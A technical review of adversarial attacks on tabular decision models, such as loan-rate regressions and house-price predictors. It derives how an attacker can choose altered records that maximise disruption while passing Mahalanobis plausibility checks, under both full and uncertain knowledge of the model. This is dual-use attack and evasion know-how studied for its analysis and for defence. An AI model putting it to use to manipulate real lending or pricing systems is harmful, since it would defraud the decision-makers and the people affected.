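The on-manifold attack by He and colleagues uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and rebuilds the record from them. The attacker changes the compressed numbers, and the network turns them back into a full record, so the altered fields tend to fit together. The researchers tested the attack on six datasets and three kinds of classifier, and counted outliers using a Mahalanobis distance between compressed records. The table compares the attack with the single-step gradient attack on one of the classifiers, a standard neural network. The last two columns combine the success rate with the share of altered records that were not outliers.

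| Dataset | Success, gradient attack | Success, autoencoder attack | Successful and not an outlier, gradient attack | Successful and not an outlier, autoencoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 95.8% | 51.0% | 20.8% | 42.6% |
| Phishing | 94.6% | 98.0% | 0% | 80.6% |
| Electricity prices | 59.6% | 80.2% | 59.6% | 77.8% |
| German credit | 98.7% | 9.4% | 21.7% | 9.4% |

The method failed on the German credit data because 1,000 records were too few to train the autoencoder well. The other results look strong, but the outlier test probably favours the attacks because it relies on the same autoencoder that produced them. The published formula also compares the distance D with the chi-squared threshold, when it should compare D². For the Adult data, where the autoencoder compresses each record to 16 numbers, the threshold is 26.3, so D should stay below 5.1. If the researchers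 used the formula as printed, a record could be about five times as far out as intended before it counted as an outlier.

*TabAttackBench* raises a similar question. On the Adult data, it counted nearly all the records from L∞ attacks as outliers, compared with 14–34% for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 20–46% for DeepFool. But its printed formula measures distance from the original record, not from the mean. By that formula, the applicant who moved from (1, 1) to (−1.5, −1.5) has a squared distance of 6.9 and is an outlier, although the new record is ordinary.

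The two studies also report conflicting results for the electricity data. In the benchmark, 60–88% of records from L∞ attacks counted as outliers, while in the autoencoder study, none from the single-step L∞ attack did. The studies used different attack budgets and partly different classifiers, but a gap this wide suggests that the outlier rate depends heavily on the test.

Matching the overall distribution doesn't guarantee that a record obeys the rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding by Stoian and colleagues that up to 99% of the records from generative models of tabular data broke known constraints.

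### Where density is a poor guide to detection

A density is a reliable guide to plausibility only if the model behind it fits the data. Suppose incomes average $80,000 with a standard deviation of $60,000, and a few people earn far more than the rest. Under a normal model, an income of −$20,000 has a D² of 2.8 and passes the 5% test for one input, while a genuine income of $250,000 has a D² of 8.0 and fails.

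The loan example may contain an impossible value of this kind. Caballero and colleagues label the applicant's last two figures, 28 and 92.9, as the percentage of credit lines without a delinquency and the loan amount in thousands of dollars. The labels look swapped, because a $28,000 loan and a 92.9% record fit an applicant who earns $90,000 much better than a $92,900 loan and a 28% record. If so, the white-box attacker submitted a percentage above 100 when it raised the last figure by a tenth, to 102.19. The penalty on implausible inputs did not prevent this, but capping the percentage at 100 in the feasible region would have.

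Exact business rules cause a different problem. If total debt always equals mortgage debt plus card debt, the covariance matrix of the three fields has no inverse, so P doesn't exist. The modeller has to drop one of the fields, and the density of the other two can't show whether the total still equals the sum. A simple validation rule would catch a mismatch.

Density also cannot replace a check against outside records. A lender who asks for a payslip compares the stated income with the true one and may tolerate almost no difference, so a false income can fail even if it is exactly average for the population. Lenders usually get credit limits and balances from a credit bureau, which puts them beyond an ordinary applicant's control. Someone with access to the lender's own database could change all seven figures after the checks.

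## Choosing an attack with full knowledge of the model

A white-box attacker can compute both Q and P, so choosing an attack is an optimisation problem with nothing left to guess. In the formulation of Caballero and colleagues, the attacker picks the z in the feasible region that maximises

w₁ (z − z′)ᵀ Q (z − z′) − w₂ (z − μ_Z)ᵀ P (z − μ_Z).

The first quadratic form is twice the disruption, and the second is D², the squared distance from the average record. The weights w₁ and w₂ express how much the attacker cares about each. Only their ratio, t = w₂/w₁, affects the choice of attack, and a cautious attacker has a high t.

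The disruption term is convex, so along any line it curves upwards or runs straight. Each further step away from the true record therefore adds at least as much as the one before. The penalty makes the other term concave, so it curves downwards in every direction. The sum of the two terms can be concave, convex or neither, and its shape determines where the best attack lies and how hard it is to find.

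### One input and one unknown

In the two-variable example, Y and Z are standard normal with correlation ρ, and the true input is 1. If the attacker can move the input by at most 2, the altered input z lies between −1 and 3. If the attacker also gives both terms equal weight (t = 1), the objective is Q(z − 1)² − z², where Q = ρ²/(1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.5, Q is 1/3 and the objective is concave, so the best attack is z = −0.5, where the slope is zero. The disruption is 0.375, and D² falls from 1 to 0.25, so the false input is also more plausible than the true one.

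With ρ = 0.8, Q is 1.78 and the objective is convex, so the best attack is at one end of the range. The objective is 6.1 at z = −1 and −1.9 at z = 3, so the attacker submits −1. Both ends are two units from the truth and cause the same disruption, but −1 is only one standard deviation from the average, while 3 is three standard deviations away.

When Q is below 1, the objective is concave and peaks at z = −Q/(1 − Q). The peak moves left as the correlation rises and reaches the edge of the range at Q = 0.5 (ρ = 0.577). Between this correlation and ρ = 0.707 (Q = 1), the peak lies outside the range, so the attacker submits −1. The objective becomes convex at ρ = 0.707, but the attacker still submits −1. This threshold matters only if the feasible region has no edge. A best attack then exists only below the threshold, because above it the attacker can always gain by making a larger change.

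### Peaks, corners and faces

With several inputs, a strictly concave objective has a single peak, which the attacker can find by solving a set of linear equations:

z − μ_Z = −(tP − Q)⁻¹ Q (z′ − μ_Z).

If the peak is feasible, it is the best attack. The minus sign means that the attacker moves the record to the other side of the mean, as in the example with ρ = 0.5. If a combination of inputs is uncorrelated with every unknown, the attacker sets it to its average, because this makes the record more plausible without reducing the disruption. If the true record equals the mean, the formula gives z = μ_Z, and the attacker does best to leave the record unchanged.

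When the objective is convex, at least one corner of the feasible region is a best attack. If the region is a box, it has 128 corners for the seven inputs of the loan example, 2,048 for the 11 house prices and about 4.2 million for the 22 sensor readings. A computer can check all of these, but each additional input doubles the number of corners.

An objective that is neither convex nor concave curves upwards in at least one direction. From any point inside the region, the attacker can improve by moving one way or the other along that direction, so the best attack must be on the boundary. Caballero and colleagues point out that it needn't be at a corner. It may lie on a face, with some inputs at their limits and others short of them, as in the house-price attack that moved eight of 11 prices by the full amount.

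### The published bounds

Caballero and colleagues let the attacker choose a weight u₁ between 0 and 1 for disruption and give plausibility the rest, u₂ = 1 − u₁. They set w₁ = u₁/|φ₁*| and w₂ = u₂/|φ₂*|, where φ₁* and φ₂* are the best values achievable for disruption and plausibility when each is optimized alone. They also derive two bounds on u₁. The objective is guaranteed to be concave when u₁ is at or below the lower bound and convex when it is at or above the upper bound. For values between the bounds, this test doesn't determine whether the objective is concave or convex.

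The bounds rely on eigenvalues, which measure how strongly a quadratic form curves along a set of perpendicular directions. Weyl's inequalities bound the eigenvalues of a sum of two matrices using the eigenvalues of each, if both lists are in the right order. The paper describes one list as the eigenvalues of Σ_ZZ, largest first, but the proof needs the eigenvalues of P, the inverse of Σ_ZZ, smallest first.

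Let q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ … ≥ qₙ be the eigenvalues of Q, and p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₙ those of P. The published conditions run through many pairs of eigenvalues, but the strictest pair decides each one. They therefore reduce to two comparisons:

- The objective is concave if t ≥ q₁/p₁, the largest eigenvalue of Q over the smallest of P.
- The objective is convex if t ≤ qₙ/pₙ, the smallest eigenvalue of Q over the largest of P.

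Both bounds are safe but can be loose, because the direction in which Q is largest is rarely the one in which P is smallest. Caballero and colleagues measured how loose they are on 1,000 random covariance matrices per setting. The bounds left open a wider range of u₁ than the range where the objective really is neither convex nor concave, but the median excess was below 0.15 in every setting. In their applied examples, the bounds leave almost all values of u₁ open, from 0.0008 to 1 for the loan and from 0.000037 to 1 for the house prices.

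The eigenvalues of Q and P depend on units, which is part of the trouble. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars changes the lower bound, although the attacker's problem is the same.

### An exact test

An exact test, derived here rather than taken from the paper, avoids both defects. It compares t with the generalised eigenvalues of Q relative to P, which are the numbers γ for which Qx = γPx has a non-zero solution x. For such an x, γ equals xᵀQx / xᵀPx, the disruption gained per unit of implausibility. The objective is concave exactly when t is at least the largest γ, convex exactly when t is at most the smallest, and neither when t is between them.

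These numbers have a statistical meaning. The first canonical correlation between Y and Z is the highest correlation that any weighted sum of the unknowns has with any weighted sum of the inputs. Each later one is the highest that remains among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), a study of how much spectral lines reveal about interstellar gas clouds, canonical correlations are the singular values of a rescaled cross-covariance matrix. In the notation used here, that matrix is

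K = Σ_YY^(−1/2) Σ_YZ Σ_ZZ^(−1/2).

The link to the attack takes three steps. Since B = Σ_YZ Σ_ZZ⁻¹, we have

B Σ_ZZ^(1/2) = Σ_YY^(1/2) K.

The covariance of the unknowns given the inputs is

S = Σ_YY^(1/2) (I − KKᵀ) Σ_YY^(1/2).

Putting both into Q = BᵀS⁻¹B gives

P^(−1/2) Q P^(−1/2) = Kᵀ (I − KKᵀ)⁻¹ K.

The eigenvalues of the left-hand side are the generalised eigenvalues of Q relative to P. If K has singular values r, those of the right-hand side are

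γ = r²/(1 − r²).

Changing the units of the inputs doesn't affect r, so it doesn't affect the test. If the attacker first transforms the inputs so that P becomes the identity matrix, the published bounds become exact too. An attacker who prefers to start from the correlations can use the method in *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods* (2017), which solves a different generalised eigenvalue problem to find them.

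With one input and one unknown, r is |ρ|, so γ = Q. If the weights are equal, the threshold is then at ρ = 0.707. A linear regression has only one non-zero canonical correlation. Its square is R², the share of the variance that the inputs explain, and γ is the ratio of explained to unexplained variance.

If there are fewer unknowns than inputs, Q maps at least one direction to zero, so the smallest γ is zero. The objective can then be convex only if t is zero, which means the attacker gives plausibility no weight. The upper bound of 1 in the loan and house-price examples is therefore exact. In the tracking example, however, Q has full rank, so the objective becomes convex once t is low enough.

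The same correlations measure how informative the inputs are. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* gives the mutual information between two sets of Gaussian variables as −½ Σ ln(1 − r²), which equals ½ Σ ln(1 + γ). In a Gaussian model, weighted sums are enough to find the strongest link. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) explains this for a single pair of variables, where no functions of the two have a correlation above |ρ|. The sum of the γ values is the average disruption an attacker causes by swapping one randomly drawn genuine record for another, which no plausibility test could distinguish from ordinary inputs.

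### The test on a regression

The earlier regression had coefficients of 0.6 for the debt ratio and −0.3 for income, with a noise variance of 0.36. Suppose both inputs are measured in standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of 0.5. The inputs then explain a variance of 0.27, so γ is 0.27/0.36 = 0.75. The published condition is stricter, since q₁/p₁ is 1.25/0.667, or 1.875. An attacker with equal weights (t = 1) has a concave problem, even though this case does not meet the published condition.

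The table gives the best attack when the true applicant is exactly average and each input may move by at most 1.

| Weight ratio t | Shape of the objective | Change in debt ratio | Change in income | Disruption | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Neither | 1 | −0.4 | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | Neither | 1 | −1 | 1.125 | 4 |
| 0 | Convex | 1 | −1 | 1.125 | 4 |

Reversing both signs gives an equally good attack. At t = 0.5 the attack lies on an edge of the box, because lowering income by the full unit would reduce plausibility more than it would increase disruption. The corner becomes best once t falls to 0.375 or less, well before the objective becomes convex.

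The attacker raises the debt ratio by a full unit when t is just below 0.75 but leaves the record alone when t is just above it. A small difference in how much two attackers fear detection can therefore mean that one makes a large change and the other makes none.

### How hard the search is

Standard software solves the concave case quickly, even with many inputs. But a single upward-curving direction is enough to make the general problem NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. *On the complexity of finding a local minimizer of a quadratic function* (2020) cites this known result in terms of a negative eigenvalue, the equivalent of an upward-curving direction when the problem is written as a minimisation, as it usually is in optimisation papers. Even testing whether a given point is better than its neighbours is NP-hard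 for a general quadratic function with linear constraints.

These results describe the worst case, but the structure of attacks makes the problem easier. The number of upward-curving directions is the number of γ values above t, which can't exceed the number of unknowns, so there is at most one for the loan and four for the house prices. Del Pia (2026) proves in *Rational Jacobi Rotations and the Complexity of Approximating Mixed Integer Quadratic Programming* that when this number is fixed, an algorithm can come as close as desired to the optimum in polynomial time. The error is measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst feasible values, and the running time grows as that fraction shrinks. The algorithm changes coordinates so that the objective is almost a sum of one-variable terms, then cuts the region into pieces. On each piece, it replaces the upward-curving terms with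 straight lines and solves the resulting convex problem.

With a single unknown, the attacker can use a simpler method. Finding the feasible record with the smallest D² for a given shift in the predicted mean is a convex problem. The attacker solves it for a grid of shifts and keeps the record with the best total. A few hundred of these small problems would be ample for the loan.

The shape of the feasible region matters as much as the curvature of the objective. If the region is an L2 ball around the true record, as with a sensor tolerance, the attacker's problem is known as the trust-region subproblem. Xia (2019), in *A survey of hidden convex optimization*, shows how a change of variables makes this problem convex, whatever the curvature of the original objective. Caballero and colleagues describe the non-concave case as generally NP-hard for convex regions, which is true of general regions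 with flat sides but too pessimistic for balls.

Timings on other quadratic problems give a rough idea of practical difficulty. Lu, Fei and colleagues (2025) tested the commercial solver Gurobi on random problems with box constraints and one other linear constraint in *Enhancing Quadratic Programming Solvers via Quadratic Nonconvex Reformulation*. Gurobi took an average of 0.26 seconds with 25 variables and 199 seconds with 45. With 50 variables, it solved three of five problems within 20 minutes. The researchers then moved all the non-convexity in each problem into one extra equation, which gives the solver tighter bounds, and Gurobi solved all five 50-variable problems in an average of 7.8 seconds.

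About half the directions in a random problem of this kind curve the wrong way, so an attack on one or a few unknowns is probably easier than a random problem of the same size. Caballero and colleagues needed less than a second for the 11 house prices with the solver CPLEX, but they call their solutions approximations because optimality was not guaranteed.

### The trade-off curve

An attacker who hasn't chosen a weight can look at the whole trade-off curve, or Pareto front, which contains every feasible attack that can't be improved on one aim without doing worse on the other. In the two-variable example with ρ = 0.8, the curve consists of the inputs from −1 to 0.

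| Submitted input | Disruption | D² | Weight ratio t that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0 | None (approached as t grows) |
| −0.25 | 1.39 | 0.06 | 8.9 |
| −0.5 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 5.3 |
| −1 | 3.56 | 1 | 3.6 or less |

An input between 0 and 1 is less disruptive than 0 and also less plausible. The first steps beyond the mean reduce plausibility only slightly. Going from 0 to −0.25 adds 0.5 to the disruption and only 0.06 to D². The last input, −1, is exactly as plausible as the truth.

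Caballero and colleagues approximate the curve by solving the problem for 21 values of the weight u₁, nearly all 0.05 apart. Evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced points on the curve. In the two-variable example without normalisation, every u₁ above 0.22 leads to −1, so 16 of the 21 values would give the same attack.

Weighted sums can also miss parts of the curve. Suppose the attacker can still raise the input by 2 but can lower it by only 0.5, so z lies between 0.5 and 3. Submitting 2 causes a disruption of 0.89 with a D² of 4, and no feasible input does better on one aim without doing worse on the other. But no weight selects it, because the attacker submits 0.5 if t is above 0.76 and 3 if t is below that. An attacker who wants the intermediate option has to set a limit on D² and maximise disruption within it.

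### What equal weights mean

In their main house-price and loan attacks, Caballero and colleagues set u₁ = u₂ = 0.5. The normalisation should put the two aims on a comparable scale, but they calculate φ₁* and φ₂* after dropping the terms that don't contain z. The size of the remaining terms therefore determines the weights w₁ and w₂, and that size depends on where zero lies on the input scale. Dropping the terms would be harmless if w₁ and w₂ were already fixed.

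The formula fails even in the two-variable example. The mean is 0 and lies in the feasible region, so φ₂* is 0 and w₂ requires a division by zero. Adding 0.5 to every value of Z, including the mean and the limits, avoids this without changing the underlying problem. The normalising constants are then 1.75Q and 0.25, so t = 7Q and the attacker submits an input 0.17 below the mean. Adding 2 instead gives constants of 5Q and 4, so t = 1.25Q and the attacker goes to the edge of the range, one unit below the mean. Both attackers have "equal weights", and the correlation does not affect either result.

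Unlike a house price, a position has no natural zero, so the same u₁ in the tracking example could describe a cautious or a bold attacker depending on the map's origin. Dividing each aim by its range over the feasible region (the best value minus the worst) would remove this dependence because the dropped constants cancel.

### A limit in place of the penalty

A hard limit avoids the weights. Let the attacker maximise disruption subject to D² ≤ L, with no other constraint. If the true record is at the mean, then

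maximum disruption = ½ γ₁ L,

where γ₁ is the largest generalised eigenvalue. The attacker reaches this by moving in the direction that belongs to γ₁ until D² equals L. With one input, ρ = 0.8 and the 5% threshold of 3.84, the maximum is 3.4, or a shift of 2.6 standard deviations.

An attacker can move the input further when its true value is away from the mean. If the true value is 1, the attacker can move it across the mean to −1.96, which raises the disruption to 7.8.

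The formula also shows a weakness of testing many inputs together. In a regression with an R² of 0.5, and so γ₁ = 1, the 5% threshold limits the shift to 2.0 standard deviations when there is one input. With seven inputs the threshold is 14.1 and the maximum shift is 3.8 standard deviations, even if the six extra inputs add nothing to the prediction. A genuine record's D² is spread over all seven dimensions, but an attacker can keep the other six average and use all of the permitted D² on the one combination that changes the rate.

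For a true record anywhere else, this is again a trust-region subproblem, because rescaling turns the limit on D² into a ball. Xia notes that it has at most one local optimum that isn't global, so there are few places where even a crude search could get stuck. Adding limits on individual inputs makes the problem harder. *Trust Region Subproblem with a Fixed Number of Additional Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) proves that it can still be solved in polynomial time when the number of linear limits is fixed, but with a box, that number grows by two for every input.

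An L2 ball around the true record is easier to combine with the plausibility limit, at least when the true record is average and the two regions share a centre. For three or more inputs, a duality result in Xia's survey then turns the attacker's problem into a semidefinite programme, a convex problem over matrices that standard software can solve.

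## Choosing an attack from beliefs about the model

A grey-box attacker can't compute Q, P or the average record μ_Z, because all three depend on parameters that only the decision-maker knows. Caballero and colleagues let this attacker put a prior distribution on the unknown parameters and maximise the average of the white-box objective over that prior. The attacker picks the z in the feasible region that maximises

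E[ w₁ (z − z′)ᵀ Q (z − z′) − w₂ (z − μ_Z)ᵀ P (z − μ_Z) ].

E averages over all the models the decision-maker might have. The attacker knows the true record z′ because they intercept it. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the prior affects the choice only through the averages E[Q], E[P] and E[Pμ_Z]. Two attackers with different beliefs will therefore submit the same record if they agree on these averages.

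Suppose the attacker knows that Y and Z are standard normal and thinks that correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 are equally likely. Q is 0.96 at a correlation of 0.7 and 4.26 at 0.9, so E[Q] is 2.61. At the average correlation of 0.8, Q is only 1.78. E[Q] is larger because Q rises more and more steeply with the correlation. Now suppose the true input is 1, the feasible range runs from −1 to 3, and t = 4. The uncertain attacker submits −1, the lowest feasible value, whereas an attacker who knew that ρ was 0.8 would submit −0.8.

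With a continuous prior, an integral replaces the sum over possibilities, as Arce and colleagues note for lists of candidate models.

### The normal-inverse-Wishart prior

For an attacker who doesn't know any of the means or covariances, Caballero and colleagues use the normal-inverse-Wishart distribution. It has four parameters:

- μ₀ is the attacker's best guess at the means.
- κ sets the attacker's confidence in that guess. Given the covariance matrix Σ, the means are normal around μ₀ with covariance Σ/κ, which is the uncertainty left after averaging κ records.
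- Ψ is a matrix that sets the centre of the attacker's beliefs about Σ. With p variables in all, the mean of Σ is Ψ/(ν − p − 1).
- ν, the degrees of freedom, sets how tightly those beliefs cluster. It must be above p + 1 for Σ to have a mean.

*Bayesian Covariance Uncertainty for Adaptive Pilot-Sampling Termination in Multi-fidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) interprets ν as the number of imaginary records behind the belief, and describes ν = p + 2 as a minimally informative choice that still has a finite mean. Caballero and colleagues used this value, which is 17 for the 15 house prices and 9 for the seven loan figures. They set κ to 5 and Ψ to the decision-maker's fitted covariance matrix. Because ν − p − 1 = 1, the attacker's average Σ equals the decision-maker's.

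These beliefs are very loose. *Bayesian inference for a covariance matrix* (2014) gives the distribution they imply for a single variance. With ν = p + 2, it is the distribution of the true variance divided by a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. If the true variance is 1, the attacker's 95% interval runs from about 0.11 to 4.6. The mean is 1, but the median is only 0.42, because a small chance of very large values raises the mean. An attacker whose beliefs are correct on average therefore thinks the variance is probably less than half its true value.

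The distribution is also inflexible. One number, ν, controls the confidence in every variance and correlation, so it can't represent the beliefs of an attacker who knows from public statistics how much incomes vary but not how they relate to debts. *Bayesian inference for a covariance matrix* adds that the prior ties large variances to correlations near 1 or −1 and small variances to correlations near zero, which an attacker may have no reason to believe.

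A normal-inverse-Wishart belief is convenient to update. If the attacker obtains n genuine records from the Gaussian distribution that the model describes, the updated belief is also normal-inverse-Wishart, with κ + n in place of κ and ν + n in place of ν.

### The expected matrices

Because Σ has an inverse-Wishart distribution, the inverse covariance matrix Λ = Σ⁻¹ has a Wishart distribution. When ν is a whole number, this is the distribution of the sum of xxᵀ over ν independent draws x from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Ω = Ψ⁻¹. The mean of Λ is νΩ. With |Y| as the number of unknowns and |Z| as the number of inputs, we can compute the two expectations in three steps.

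1. The block of Λ that belongs to the inputs has mean E[Λ_ZZ] = νΩ_ZZ.
2. P equals Λ_ZZ − Λ_ZY Λ_YY⁻¹ Λ_YZ, a form called a Schur complement. The Schur complement of a Wishart matrix is itself Wishart, with |Y| fewer degrees of freedom. The matching scale matrix is Ψ_ZZ⁻¹, so E[P] = (ν − |Y|) Ψ_ZZ⁻¹.
3. Q equals Λ_ZZ − P, so E[Q] = νΩ_ZZ − (ν − |Y|) Ψ_ZZ⁻¹.

Replacing Ψ_ZZ⁻¹ in the last line with Ω_ZZ − Ω_ZY Ω_YY⁻¹ Ω_YZ gives the published result, Property 6:

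E[Q] = (ν − |Y|) Ω_ZY Ω_YY⁻¹ Ω_YZ + |Y| Ω_ZZ

E[P] = (ν − |Y|) Ψ_ZZ⁻¹.

Caballero and colleagues use these matrices to extend their concavity and convexity bounds to the grey-box problem. The exact test based on generalised eigenvalues also applies, with E[Q] and E[P] in place of Q and P.

### The linear terms

The linear terms in these formulas, v and Pμ_Z, both have simple expectations. Caballero and colleagues argue that the terms have no convenient distribution and therefore no convenient expectation, so they use sampling instead of solving the problem with the formulas. The derivation below was done for this report and does not come from their paper.

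The first follows from the identity v = −2Qz′. Since the attacker knows z′,

E[v] = −2 E[Q] z′.

For the second, hold Σ fixed and average over the means first. P is then fixed too, and the average of μ_Z is μ₀ (strictly, the part of μ₀ that belongs to the inputs) whatever Σ is. Averaging over Σ afterwards gives

E[Pμ_Z] = E[P] μ₀.

The grey-box objective is therefore

w₁ (z − z′)ᵀ E[Q] (z − z′) − w₂ (z − μ₀)ᵀ E[P] (z − μ₀) − w₂|Z|/κ.

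This is a quadratic programme, which the attacker can solve with the white-box methods. The last term comes from uncertainty about the means, which, given Σ, adds trace(P Σ_ZZ)/κ = |Z|/κ to the expected D². In the house-price example, this is 11/5 = 2.2 for every possible record, including the true one. Because the addition is the same for every record, κ doesn't affect the choice, and an attacker who barely knows the average house prices submits the same record as one who is certain of them, provided that their best guesses agree.

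For example, if there are two variables, Ψ is the identity matrix and ν = 4, then E[Q] = 1 and E[P] = 3. If the true input is 1, the weights are equal and μ₀ = 0, the attacker maximises (z − 1)² − 3z² and submits z = −0.5.

The argument about the means requires only that the attacker's expected mean be the same for every Σ. It therefore covers the other two applications as well. In the loan example, the attacker's beliefs about the regression are separate from those about applicants' figures. The noise variance σ² has an inverse-gamma distribution with shape 4 and scale 2, and the coefficients are normal around their true values β with covariance σ²I. The average of 1/σ² is then 4/2 = 2, and

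E[Q] = E[ββᵀ/σ²] = 2ββᵀ + I (with the true β on the right).

The prior for the seven inputs gives E[P] = 9P. The factor does not include |Y| because this prior covers only the inputs. The loan attacker could therefore have avoided sampling too.

### Sample average approximation

The tracking example does need sampling, because the attacker is unsure of several variances that add up inside the covariance matrix of the readings, and the average inverse of such a sum has no simple formula. An attacker who wanted to set separate beliefs about correlations and standard deviations would also need sampling.

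Sample average approximation replaces the expectation with an average over simulated models:

1. Draw J models from the prior. For a normal-inverse-Wishart prior, this means drawing Σ first and then the means given Σ.
2. Compute Q, P, v and Pμ_Z for each model.
3. Average each of them over the J models.
4. Solve the resulting quadratic programme as if the averages were the true values.

The programme in the last step has one variable per input no matter how many models the attacker draws, so a larger J adds only preparation time. The attacker can also skip sampling the means, because the formulas above give the linear terms from the averages of Q and P without the extra noise that sampling would add.

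In the two-variable example with ν = 4 and κ = 5, the exact answer is −0.5. An attacker who averaged 25 models would typically miss it by about 0.25, and averaging 10,000 would reduce the error to about 0.01. Sampling errors can do more harm when the objective isn't concave, because a slight change in the averages can move the best attack from one corner of the feasible region to another.

The attacker's estimate of how well the attack will do is also too optimistic, because the attacker picks the record that suits the particular models in the sample. *Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* (2024) uses the general result that the best value found on a sample is, on average, at least as high as the true optimum, and that this bias shrinks as the sample grows. Scoring the chosen record on a fresh sample of models removes the bias, and Caballero and colleagues used 10,000 simulations to score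 their house-price attacks.

### Stochastic gradient ascent

The other method improves the attack a little after each draw. The attacker starts from some feasible record and repeats four steps:

1. Draw one model from the prior.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective under that model, r = 2w₁Q(z − z′) − 2w₂P(z − μ_Z). It points in the direction of steepest improvement.
3. Divide r by its length, and move the record a distance α in that direction.
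4. If the move would leave the feasible region, deflect it so that the record stays inside.

The attacker stops once the record barely changes between steps. In the house-price example, the threshold was a change of less than 0.0001 units, or $10. With a fixed α, the basic method can't meet this rule inside the region because every step has the same length. Caballero and colleagues tested three refinements from deep learning that adapt the steps. AdaGrad divides the step for each input by the square root of the sum of that input's past squared gradients, so steps shrink over time. RMSProp replaces the sum with a weighted average that gives older gradients less weight. Adam also averages the gradients themselves, which smooths the path, and corrects both averages for having started at zero.

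With one input, rescaling every gradient to unit length leaves only its sign, so the attacker settles where upward and downward steps are equally frequent. The median gradient is zero there, but the best attack is where the mean gradient is zero. In the two-variable example with the means known, the basic method would settle near −0.24 instead of −0.5. The published update rules for AdaGrad and RMSProp contain the same rescaled vector, but the rule for Adam doesn't.

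The starting point also matters. With a known correlation of 0.8 and equal weights, the objective is lowest at 2.29. An attacker who starts above 2.29 and climbs the objective ends at 3, missing the much better attack at −1.

Gradient ascent offers little benefit for this objective, because an attacker who can draw models can average their matrices instead. It would be more useful if the objective weren't quadratic. Suppose a filter rejects records with a D² above 3.84, and the attacker wants to maximize the chance that a record is accepted. The attacker then needs to know more than E[P]. In the same example, an attacker who is certain of the mean thinks that an input of −1 has a 28% chance of being rejected, although its D² under the true model is only 1. Uncertainty about the mean would also affect this attacker's choice.

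### Why correct average beliefs change the attack

Suppose the attacker's average covariance matrix is exactly the true one, so that Ψ = cΣ with c = ν − p − 1. Then Ω_ZZ = (Q + P)/c and Ω_ZY Ω_YY⁻¹ Ω_YZ = Q/c, where Q and P are the true matrices. Putting these into Property 6 gives

E[Q] = (νQ + |Y|P)/c

E[P] = (ν − |Y|)P/c.

Caballero and colleagues observe that E[Q] differs from Q even when the attacker's beliefs are true in expectation. For the house prices, for example, E[Q] is 17Q + 4P and E[P] is 13P.

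The multiple of Q arises because the attacker overestimates the model's precision. Disruption is a shift measured relative to the prediction's variance, and the average of 1/variance is greater than 1/(average variance).

The multiple of P comes from uncertainty about the regression coefficients. The attacker's average B is correct, but disruption depends on the square of the shift. If a coefficient is really zero and the attacker thinks it might be 0.3 or −0.3, both values add to the expected disruption rather than cancelling out. The attacker therefore expects to cause disruption in every direction, including the seven or more that have no effect on the four predicted house prices.

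Would the problem go away if the attacker's beliefs were correct on average about the inverse covariance matrix instead? Setting Ψ = νΣ achieves that, and gives

E[Q] = Q + (|Y|/ν)P

E[P] = (1 − |Y|/ν)P.

The sum is now right, but the attacker has moved a share |Y|/ν of P from implausibility to disruption, which is 4/17, or 24%, for the house prices. Any other multiple of Σ gives the same proportions between the two matrices, and so the same attack if the weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed. The attacker can reduce this share only by using a larger ν.

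The gap has a compact form in terms of the generalised eigenvalues γ, which measure the disruption gained per unit of implausibility. In the attacker's eyes, each γ becomes

(νγ + |Y|)/(ν − |Y|).

This is always larger than γ, so the uncertain attacker overestimates the reward from every direction. A direction with no effect appears to have a γ of |Y|/(ν − |Y|), which is 0.31 for the house prices.

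An uncertain attacker may therefore alter a record that a fully informed attacker would leave alone. In the earlier regression on debt ratio and income, γ was 0.75, so an attacker with t = 1 gained nothing by changing an average applicant's figures. With ν = 5, the perceived γ is (3.75 + 1)/4 = 1.19. If each figure can move by at most 1, the attacker now raises the debt ratio by 1 and lowers income by 0.18. The disruption is 0.60, but D² rises from 0 to 1.62, so the true objective falls from 0 to −0.43.

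Under the loan prior, E[Q] = 2ββᵀ + I. The identity matrix raises the attacker's expected score for any change to the record, measured in thousands of dollars or percentage points, whether or not the change affects the rate. For the changes in the white-box attack on the loan, with the rate in percentage points, the first term contributes about 0.7 to the expected score and the identity matrix contributes 230. An attacker with these beliefs mostly tries to move the record as far as possible, subject to the plausibility penalty, and has little reason to favor changes that affect the rate.

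### The two-variable example again

The true input is again 1, the range runs from −1 to 3, and the weights are equal. The attacker's average covariance matrix equals the true one and ν = 4, so E[Q] = 4Q + 1 and E[P] = 3. The table shows how this attacker and a white-box attacker score under the true model.

| Correlation ρ | Attacker | Submitted input | Disruption | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
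| 0 | White-box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Grey-box | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | White-box | −0.5 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Grey-box | −1 | 0.667 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | White-box | −1 | 3.56 | 6.11 |
| 0.8 | Grey-box | −1 | 3.56 | 6.11 |

At ρ = 0, no input can disrupt the prediction, so the white-box attacker submits the average. The grey-box attacker goes past the average, which makes the input less plausible without disrupting the prediction. The attempt is still reasonable given this attacker's beliefs, because with ν = 4 they assign a 39% probability to a correlation greater than 0.5 in absolute value.

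At ρ = 0.5, the grey-box attacker does more damage than the white-box attacker but achieves a lower objective value, because D² rises from 0.25 to 1. At ρ = 0.8, both attackers want to go beyond the edge of the range, so the difference in their beliefs has no effect.

The next table shows how the attack at ρ = 0.5 changes as ν grows.

| ν | E[Q] | E[P] | Submitted input | Disruption | True objective |
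|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.33 | 3.00 | −1 | 0.667 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −1 | 0.667 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 1.12 | −0.68 | 0.468 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 1.02 | −0.53 | 0.391 | 0.50 |
| Full knowledge | 0.33 | 1.00 | −0.5 | 0.375 | 0.50 |

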